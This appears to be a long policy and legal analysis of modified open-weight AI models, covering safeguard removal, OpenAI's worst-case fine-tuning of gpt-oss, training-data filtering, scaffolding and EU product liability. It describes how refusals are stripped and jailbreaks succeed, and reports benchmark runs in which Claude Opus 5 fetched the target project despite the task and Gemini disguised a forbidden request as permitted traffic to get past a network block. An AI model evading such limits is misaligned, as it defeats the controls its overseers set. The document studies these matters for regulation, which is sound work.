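Removing the safeguards from a large, recent model costs more. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, is one of the best open-weight models at hacking. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded in 56. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. If all of that were spent on renting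 chips at the prices assumed earlier, it would buy about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than 3 per cent of the European Commission's lowest fixed threshold for modifiers, which is a third of 10²³ operations.

Removing safeguards also takes less skill now. It generally required some knowledge of a model's internal workings until November 2025, when a programmer released a free tool that automates the job. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the research company 10a Labs (2026) counted about 89 new models with their safeguards removed each month on Hugging Face before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards.

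10a Labs found 3,471 models with their safeguards removed that were published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. An earlier study, Lin, Li and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on the site. These averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 6,500 models had tags advertising that their safeguards had been removed.

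These counts measure different things, and none is exact. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and did not measure the model's error rate. The most downloaded model in the 2025 study was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer had released as a raw base model with no refusals to remove. About 41 per cent of the models that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of this size run on ordinary laptops but are generally much less capable than a model like GLM-5.3, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the danger.

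### The people who copy and sell them

The people who remove refusals from models are mostly not the people who publish compressed copies. Only 24 per cent of those who remove refusals do both, and three accounts produced 52 per cent of all the compressed copies. Hugging Face has since removed one of the three, but 10a Labs says that the account's files still exist in copies made by others.

Compressing a model stores its weights less precisely, which changes nearly every weight slightly but doesn't change what the model refuses to do. Someone who compresses and republishes a model whose refusals were already removed therefore alters the file without making the change that worries regulators. A law that covered only the person who removed the refusals would miss the people who supply most of the copies, so it should apply to anyone who knowingly publishes such a model.

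Some companies sell access to these models. Venice.ai commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. It also sells access to mainstream closed models. Mills describes a start-up that has offered stripped models, including a version of GLM-5.3, since September 2026, with prices starting at $20 a month. The service includes audit logs and lets business customers set their own blocking rules. Mills reports that the start-up's models have written code for stealing saved passwords and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens, but does not say whether an expert checked the instructions. Regulators can find such a company far more easily than a pseudonymous hobbyist, and it has revenue to pay for testing.

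Hugging Face's own rules rely on a purpose test. They prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but they do not clearly prohibit removing a model's refusals. In October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version with its safeguards removed, under a less explicit name, and the company did not explain the difference. Uploaders can easily evade a purpose test that depends on the label by renaming the file.

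### Lawful uses

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on models with their safeguards removed on GitHub, where programmers share code. It classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for writing malware. The others could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Across the whole set, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools and another 16 per cent processed documents.

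Models with their safeguards removed are useful in cybersecurity. A company may hire a tester to break into its network before a criminal does, and the tester needs working attack code, which many models refuse to write. In Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. Safety researchers use these models too, so a rule against making them would prevent developers from running the most useful safety test available for an open-weight model.

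### A new system, or the old one exposed

One argument for treating a stripped model as a new system is that it behaves differently for users. It will explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, when the original would refuse. The original developer's test results also no longer describe the model people are using, because the developer tested a version that included the refusals.

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In the company's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked the model for long answers about how to create biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused. After the researchers trained it to comply and to perform better in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. An examiner who looked only at what each version did for a user could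 easily put them in different legal categories. The EU's standard of significant change supports separating them, and some scholars would class such changes as substantial.

The opposing argument is that removing refusals does not give a model new knowledge of chemistry. That knowledge was already in the weights when the original developer published them, and the modifier only made it easier to access. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that it does nothing more than turn a model into "an answering machine".

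The gpt-oss results also support this view. The safety-trained model refused often on only one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests. The other three used harmless substitutes for dangerous work, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the model answered them normally. An examiner could therefore have measured much of the model's relevant ability without removing its safeguards.

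Removing a model's safeguards also makes more difference if they worked well in the first place. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside confirmation would be useful. If the figures are right, a copy of GLM-5.3 without safeguards gives a determined user little that they couldn't already get from the original.

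The opposing case is the better account of where the danger came from. If the law treated every stripped copy as a new system, the original developer could blame whoever removed the safeguards for an ability that the developer itself had released. But publishing a stripped copy is still harmful, because users no longer need the skill or patience to get past the model's refusals. A law can put duties on both the developer and the publisher, as with gun kits, so it does not have to decide that only one of them made the dangerous system.

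### OpenAI's worst-case study

If the original developer is responsible for what its model can do once someone removes the safeguards, it needs a way to test this before release. Developers of open-weight models had mostly estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI decided whether to release gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

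The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could pay for a lot of further training but not for building a comparable model from scratch. They worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

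They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal collections. They also had another model insert mistakes into laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 exercises from hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden code. They reserved the professional-level exercises for the final test.

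OpenAI compared the result with o3, one of its closed models. In biology, the comparison also included three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy requires particular caution. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

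The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran four further tests. The model did about as well as o3 overall on these and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. According to the researchers, most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them. Some attackers could make that many attempts on their own copy of a program, but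 that many against a live network would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. The researchers also found that another open-weight model already did about as well on most biology tests as the version OpenAI planned to release. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the model.

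The study may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Its training sets were small and contained no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools around the model were simple. The researchers also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although a skilled attacker might try to. But the study probably makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance over other open-weight models than it was, because the researchers did not give those models the same dangerous training.

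The cybersecurity result has also become a poor guide to open-weight models. A year later, GLM-5.3 built complete browser attacks in 12 per cent of attempts. A finding that one model cannot readily be made dangerous applies only to that model and the methods available at the time.

### Measuring "readily" before release

OpenAI's study suggests a more exact way to judge whether someone can "readily" convert a model than the list of factors in gun law. A law could specify the attacker's budget, skills and tools, and the level of ability the converted model must reach. The original developer would then try to convert its model within those limits and measure the result. If the converted model reached the specified level, the original would count as readily convertible. The developer would know this before deciding whether to publish the weights.

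The attacker's budget would largely determine what the test covered. Most people would call a $1,200 conversion easy, but few would say the same of one that costs $1 million and needs a team of specialists. With the smaller budget, the developer would mainly remove refusals and measure the model's underlying ability. With the larger budget, it could also teach the model new skills. OpenAI's study is therefore closer to a worst-case test than to an ordinary test of convertibility. Legislators could still prefer the larger budget, because conversion often gets cheaper after release and nobody can recall the released weights.

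Legislators would also have to choose whether to judge a model by an absolute level of danger or by comparison with models that people can already download. OpenAI considered both. A comparison avoids penalising a developer for releasing something that makes no practical difference, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could add up to a dangerous model. NTIA, the US agency that studied open weights under President Biden's 2023 executive order, similarly wrote that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. An absolute level is therefore the better legal test, although legislators would have to revise it if it proved too strict or too lax.

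NTIA also worried that evidence of a model's risks might appear only after its release. Testing a deliberately modified version before release reduces that problem, but only for methods the developer thinks of and tries hard enough to use. OpenAI itself chose the attacker, tests and threshold, and then decided whether to release the model. It published an unusually detailed account, but it had a commercial interest in a reassuring result.

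Z.ai's experience shows why a developer's promise to test is not enough. In August 2026 the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards easily a few weeks later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that developers often disclose little about how they carry out misuse tests, which makes the results hard to verify or compare. A regulator could solve part of this problem by obtaining the weights before release and repeating the conversion itself.

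### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that fails such a test could try to make refusals harder to remove or to keep the model from having much dangerous knowledge. Moonshot tried the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to its page on Kimi's website, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage.

Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during this further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the increase to security material in two places, a large body of general text and the tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then gave several models the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw,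 and three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. Without it, the further training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. A likely reason is that understanding complicated software well enough to repair it provides most of what is needed to attack it. Moonshot kept the programming tasks, and the model seems to have gained much of its hacking ability from them.

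Moonshot says it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that were better at hacking than any AI already available. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Outsiders cannot check the comparison, because Moonshot designed the test and ran it internally. But few developers publish scores with and without a safety measure, and a regulator could reasonably require them to.

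K3.1 Pro also shows a weakness in how the EU treats modifications. Because Moonshot made both versions, K3.1 Pro may not count as a new model even though its score on this test more than doubled. Removing K3's refusals might change its knowledge far less. Under a functional test, K3.1 Pro would be the more important change, and Moonshot would get credit for the removal only if the legal threshold lay between 81 and 90.5 per cent.

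OpenAI had found an even weaker effect from reducing biology data. It filtered hazardous documents out of the training data for gpt-oss and also cut several biology collections by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the cut, perhaps because a model can still learn a fact from half as many examples.

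More thorough filtering has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with text related to biological threats removed, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning. They did better than models with other defences in every comparison except one, in which an attack that interfered with the model's internal calculations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions.

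The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This restored none of the filtered knowledge, but it weakened two defences that developers add after the main training. Filtering is therefore especially useful against accidental changes, such as those a small company might make while adapting a model to its own documents.

The result does not prove that filtering can stop a well-funded attacker. By the usual formula, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would cost less than $20 at the chip prices assumed earlier. The attacker's main expense would be finding and preparing the dangerous text. The attacker in OpenAI's study could afford far more training and could pay experts for data. Developers must also decide what to filter out before the most expensive stage of training, so they cannot easily correct a mistake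 later.

Moonshot had promised K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and Stokel-Walker found someone advertising an "unrestricted" version by 11 November. Removing the model's refusals would not replace the missing security data, but a modifier could train it on new material to try to restore its lost hacking ability. The loss is small, at 9.5 points, but nobody appears to have published a test of how much further training would be needed to reverse it.

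O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. A modifier could therefore give a model some of the knowledge its developer left out without changing its weights.

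## Scaffolding: new abilities from unchanged weights

One kind of scaffolding is a search tool that supplies facts missing from a model's training. How much scaffolding adds to a model's abilities depends on the model and the task.

### One model, several scaffolds

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, each of which asks for a change to a real software project. Each model tried every task in three scaffolds, with 50 minutes per task. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have the 30-second limit. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

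| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold hardly affected the two stronger models' scores, but it moved Inkling's by 7.5 points. Kimi K3 also used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent (2.6 million) as in Pi (1.3 million), while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports a more than twentyfold difference in cost between two scaffolds running the same model, mostly because of how they used the host's cache of already processed text.

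A model that solves 97 per cent of the tasks has little room to improve, so these scores may understate what a scaffold can do. Gaps are wider on some other tests. *GameLogicBench* (2026) reports that Qwen-3.8-Max solved 26 per cent of video-game programming tasks in one scaffold and 44 per cent in another. *JFinBench* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 74.7 on Japanese financial certification exams in mini-swe-agent but only 43.9 in Kimi Code, its own developer's scaffold. The newer Kimi K3 scored 90.1 and 91.0 in the same two scaffolds.

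*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 per cent of 50 command-line tasks in a scaffold called Goose and 46 per cent in another called OpenCode. That is a difference of four tasks, which could be chance. The model used 36,950 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1,546,977 in OpenCode, about 42 times as many, although part of that gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens.

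Older models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking on an earlier programming test, and finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a difference of nearly 48 points for a single model on another set of tests. Gaps that large may result as much from a bad scaffold lowering the score as from a good one raising it.

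Comparing two scaffolds also does not show how much a model gains from having one at all. *AgentSynth* (2025) comes closer, using tasks that involve operating a computer. The simplest version of each system chose its next click or keystroke directly from the screen, and a fuller version added planning and self-checking. These additions roughly doubled the success rates of the two weaker models on the easiest tasks.

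### The gain expressed as training compute

It is hard to compare 15 points on one test with 8 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how many times more training compute would have bought the same improvement, and takes four steps:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the addition.
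2. Measure how well it performs with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the addition would need to reach the improved score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is a scaffold called LATS, which has a model try several possible next steps, test them, reflect on failures and continue from the most promising one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Outside estimates of training compute are about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the scaffold's benefit was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. The scaffold needed no training, but it used about 80 times as much compute to run each problem, because it could try five options at each of eight stages and called the model twice for each option.

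Those two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. On this one test, a scaffold let a model well below the threshold outperform a model above it. This result doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous, because extra training usually improves a model at many tasks, while a scaffold may help with only a few.

The measure cannot be calculated when a model without the addition cannot do the task at all. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that planned chemical syntheses and carried them out with laboratory robots. No amount of training would let a model without equipment mix chemicals, so there is no C′ to estimate. The measure can also give extreme values when data are scarce. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering test from only two data points, and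 warned that the figure was very uncertain.

The 2026 coding studies report scores and token counts rather than compute-equivalent gains, so they do not directly show whether scaffolds have become more or less valuable since LATS. In a related approach, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trains models to reproduce without a scaffold what another model does with one. Models of the same size performed worse than the scaffolded original, while larger ones narrowed or closed the gap. This supports the idea that a scaffold can substitute for a bigger model.

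Some of the benefit may simply come from more computation at run time. In tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that higher-scoring scaffolds cost more to run. But higher scores could also be the cause of the higher costs, because a system that reaches more levels has more to play.

### Why training-compute tests record zero

A modifier who builds a scaffold uses no training tokens and so adds no training compute, even if the compute-equivalent gain is 10 or more. The modifier's share under the EU's one-third test is therefore zero, and the compute totals under the American state laws do not change. California's vetoed SB 1047 mentioned copies "combined with other software" only to class them as derivatives of the original.

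A regulator could instead count the compute used to run the system, but that would measure how much people use the system rather than how much anyone has changed it. Kimi K3 has roughly 50 billion active parameters and performs about two operations per token for each one. It needs 2.6 million tokens per solved programming task, which comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or fewer if the software reuses earlier calculations. At that rate, it would pass the European Commission's lowest fixed threshold for modifiers after about 130,000 solved tasks. A busy software company might reach that total, but a criminal who needed to break into one network would not.

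The computation is also hard to count. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several parties can share it, that it is often unclear what counts as a single run, and that one agent may reuse results another agent stored.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, which also gives a fairly simple test for whether a component of a product counts as a model or part of one. The original weights and a fine-tuning adapter count. The operator's standing instructions, a database of documents and the setting that controls randomness do not. A filter that screens answers may count if it has its own trained parameters, but not if it is only a list of rules. An agent with memory and tools is a system rather than just a model.

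A model sold with built-in tools is a borderline case. Suppose a developer trains a model to request a web search whenever it lacks a fact, and sells it with a program that runs the searches. The customer sees one product, which the developer calls a model. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the weights that produce the requests are the model, and the search program is part of the system. They argue that a seller who packages the two together still has a model provider's duties. Composer 2 is an example of such a package. Cursor trained it in an imitation of its own editor and sells it only inside its products.

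The parts are easier to separate when the weights are open. A company could create a new system by downloading the weights, leaving out the search program and connecting the unchanged model to a program that makes bank payments.

An ability can also move from the system into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how step-by-step reasoning began as an external technique for GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1. It predicts that the best general ideas in scaffolding will also be built into models. Users might notice little difference, but the duties could pass from a system provider to a model provider. Sun and colleagues accept that the boundary between model and system only exists to ensure that someone has each duty, and that lawmakers should revise it if it stops matching who controls what.

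They leave open whether the tools an agent can use are part of its system. Including every outside service would be odd, since a bank's payment network would then be part of thousands of AI systems. Including the connection to the network makes more sense, because the person who builds the system chooses it.

### Whether a scaffolded model is a new covered system

The case for treating a scaffolded model as a newly regulated system is that scaffolding can change both the system's abilities and its access to the world. A model that can describe a chemical synthesis as a chatbot could perform one if it were connected to laboratory robots. The original developer's tests of the weights cannot show whether the resulting agent is safe, because the developer did not choose the robots or decide what they could do without approval. Williams and colleagues count anyone who builds a scaffold around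 another company's model as a downstream developer, just like someone who fine-tunes it.

The main objection is that the class would be enormous, including email programs that draft replies, shops' chatbots and most other software that uses AI. These products also change constantly. *GameLogicBench*, Dan and colleagues' study and *JFinBench*, published in September, October and November 2026, used versions 2.1.177, 2.1.278 and 2.1.306 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. If each version created a new covered system, regulators could not examine them all.

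Anyone can also rebuild a scaffold. The mini-swe-agent developers advertise it as 100 lines of code, yet Kimi K3 solved nearly every task with it. Like the gun parts in *Thompson/Center*, such programs have obvious lawful uses. Requiring a licence to publish them would burden ordinary programmers and barely delay criminals.

The objection is convincing for general-purpose scaffolds. It also gives the original developer a reason to test its model with good scaffolds before release, since other people will use them. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best additions available and leaving a safety margin for later ones. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a model as able to do a dangerous task if it succeeded even 10 per cent of the time. But no such test can cover every laboratory, bank account or power station that someone might later connect the model to.

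### Duties attached to uses and permissions

Legislators could regulate what people use scaffolds for or allow them to do, rather than the scaffolds themselves. The EU's high-risk rules already depend on use. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* favours rules based on how far an agent operates on its own. A rule about permissions might apply to anyone who lets an AI system spend money, alter official records or run code on other people's computers without a person's approval. It would not cover a system that only searches documents and drafts text.

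Permissions can matter even when the weights and the scaffold stay the same. When Dan and colleagues left internet access open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to be changing. They then blocked every connection except the one to the model, which prevented this. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a forbidden request as permitted traffic, and the block stopped that too. A legal test should therefore be based on the limits that software enforces, not on instructions given to the model.

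A permission rule would have to distinguish a sealed test machine from a company's live servers, because nearly every programming scaffold can run code. It would also miss some of the worst dangers. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent needs only text, and a criminal running a model at home can grant every permission without telling anyone. The rule suits businesses, but it cannot replace duties on the developers of dangerous models.

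### When three parties are involved

Suppose an online shop runs Kimi K3 in a free scaffold that volunteers maintain, and connects the system to its payment account. The system then refunds thousands of orders that customers never returned. Moonshot and the volunteers can blame the shop, which can in turn blame the model or the scaffold.

AlienChat's developers similarly argued in a Shanghai court that the model they had used could already produce sexual text. The court looked instead at the instructions they had given the model and how they had set its safety limits and designed the conversations. That reasoning would count against the shop, which chose to let the system issue refunds and could have capped them. But the people who built AlienChat also ran it, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a scaffold's maker and its user.

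The scaffold's maker should be responsible for the features it controls. If the scaffold offered an approval step for large payments and the step did not work, the maker would be at fault. Makers can also learn how their scaffolds tend to fail. Vats and Golev found the same failure patterns with both models they tested. OpenHands, the third scaffold in their study, sometimes submitted plausible but wrong solutions, while Goose more often stopped when it was stuck. A company that sells a scaffold could reasonably be required to test for such patterns and warn customers, though the same duty might drive volunteers to stop publishing theirs.

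Some failures come only from combining parts that might each work well elsewhere. In Dan and colleagues' tests, the scaffolds Pi and OpenCode supplied a copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the one the grading software used. In 13 runs, the model rebuilt a component with the scaffold's copy, and the grading software then crashed.

Only someone who has all the parts can test for a failure like that, so whoever combines them should have the main duty to test. In the example, that is the shop, which would need accurate information from Moonshot and the scaffold's makers. If the shop had bought a finished refund agent from a software company, that company would have combined the parts and should test them together. The shop would still be responsible for any permissions it added.

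## Civil liability for harm done by a modified model

A shop's refund agent can cause harm even if the shop tested it properly, and the party required to test a model need not be the one who pays for the harm. Regulatory duties are meant to prevent harm, so they belong with whoever can test or change the model. Because liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, it also matters who has money and whom a court can reach.

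A company that modifies a model can have a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act without being liable for a particular harm under the EU's new product liability rules, and vice versa. Cursor probably took on those duties when it built Composer 2. But if Composer 2 deleted another company's source code, that company would have no claim under the product liability rules, which exclude professional data. A start-up that spends $8 on removing a model's refusals and sells the result is far below the one-third compute test, yet it could owe full compensation to a customer whom the model injures.

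### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Under the new directive, victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

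The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer stores it on a device or uses it over the internet. Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes information, such as the text of an e-book or a program's source code, from what counts as a product. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that they are information too. This argument is weak because people publish weights mainly so that computers can run them, as Rozenshtein pointed out when discussing free speech. Hacker and Holweg also read the directive as covering models.

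A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so someone who loses money because of a chatbot's bad investment advice would have to rely on other national law.

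Few victims could explain what went wrong inside a neural network, so the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

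### When a modifier counts as the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law has its own threshold for a substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

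This wording fits open-weight models badly. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and open-weight licences usually let anyone modify the model. Read literally, such a licence would leave the original developer in control of changes it has never seen, and the modifier would not become a manufacturer under this clause. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to other people's components merely by making them technically possible or failing to prohibit them, which suggests a narrower reading. An open licence goes further by expressly permitting changes, but courts should still require consent to the particular change, because a developer does not control changes it does not know about.

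The condition about foresight causes another problem because, read literally, it means that a change the developer foresaw is not substantial. OpenAI foresaw that people would remove the refusals from gpt-oss, and it tested a version without them. On the literal reading, the more carefully a developer studies the removal of its safeguards, the weaker the case for treating the person who removes them as a manufacturer. The drafters were presumably thinking of changes that a manufacturer has planned for and made safe, and courts should read the condition that way.

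Many companies that modify models commercially will count as manufacturers anyway, because the term also covers anyone who develops a product or presents it under their own name. A company that sells a modified model under its own brand therefore counts as a manufacturer, however small its change.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the directive and the AI Act should share one threshold. They reason that the AI Act is the more specific safety law for AI, so its definition of a substantial modification should apply, and every new provider should automatically be a new manufacturer. A shared threshold would be convenient for companies, but the AI Act's definition refers to a conformity assessment, which providers of general-purpose models do not carry out. Under Hacker and Holweg's combined test of compute and consequences, changing a model's weights to remove its refusals would count as a substantial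 modification.

### Open-source software and the defences

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software in an open repository is not commercial in itself, but it becomes so if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data in return for any purpose other than improving its security, compatibility or ability to work with other programs. Free supply can also be commercial, so the directive may well cover a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. The exclusion might not apply at all to a model whose licence restricts use, because recital 14 describes open-source software as free for anyone to run, change and redistribute.

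An original developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge then available. A modifier who became a manufacturer through a substantial modification can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. For example, someone who replaced an electric bicycle's motor could use this defense if the defect was a cracked frame. But fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so a modified model may have no unaffected part, and a court would have to compare how the original and modified models behave.

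### A customer assistant in three versions

Suppose a chain of hardware shops offers a free online assistant built on an open-weight model that someone has fine-tuned on product manuals. A customer asks whether she can run a paraffin heater in a closed bedroom. The assistant tells her she can, and carbon monoxide from the heater injures her.

In the first version, the chain did the fine-tuning itself. The original model answers such questions correctly, and the mistake came from a faulty manual in the chain's data. The chain is liable if the court finds the assistant defective. The customer paid nothing, but that doesn't matter because the chain supplied the assistant in the course of business. The chain also put its own name on the assistant, so she doesn't have to prove that the fine-tuning was a substantial modification. The chain might argue that bad advice is information, not a product.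 She can reply that the defective product is the software that generated the advice, since recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage when it runs. The original developer has a good defence because the defect did not exist when it released the model.

In the second version, a hobbyist fine-tuned the model and posted it for free. If the customer ran the model at home, she would have no claim against him under the directive and would probably have to prove negligence under national law. If the chain built his model into its assistant, she could claim from the chain, but still not from the hobbyist under the directive. Companies therefore have a strong reason to test free models before using them. If the hobbyist had charged for the model, he could be liable too.

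In the third version, the original model already gave the wrong answer. Its developer is liable as the maker of a defective component if it released the model commercially. The chain is also liable, because a manufacturer is responsible for the components it builds into its product. The customer can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The defence about unaffected parts may not help the chain, because it applies only to people who became manufacturers by substantially modifying a product. If a university had released the model outside any commercial activity, the chain would have to pay alone.

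Hacker and Holweg's comparison of the original and modified models could distinguish the first version from the third. If only the modified model gives the harmful answer in a statistically significant share of cases, they would hold the modifier liable. If the original does too, they would hold its developer liable, and if the modification made an existing problem worse, they would hold both liable. This test is sensible for factual mistakes but less suitable for removed safeguards. If the original refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen and the modified copy does explain it, the test makes only the modifier liable, although the original developer supplied the knowledge.

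Harms outside the directive, such as defamation, fall under national law. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its search box was suggesting defamatory phrases. They expect courts to impose a similar duty on developers and modifiers of language models. A company that runs its own service can comply with such a duty, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct copies on other people's computers. Victims also have to prove fault in most of these cases, and the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier.

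### Altered products in American law

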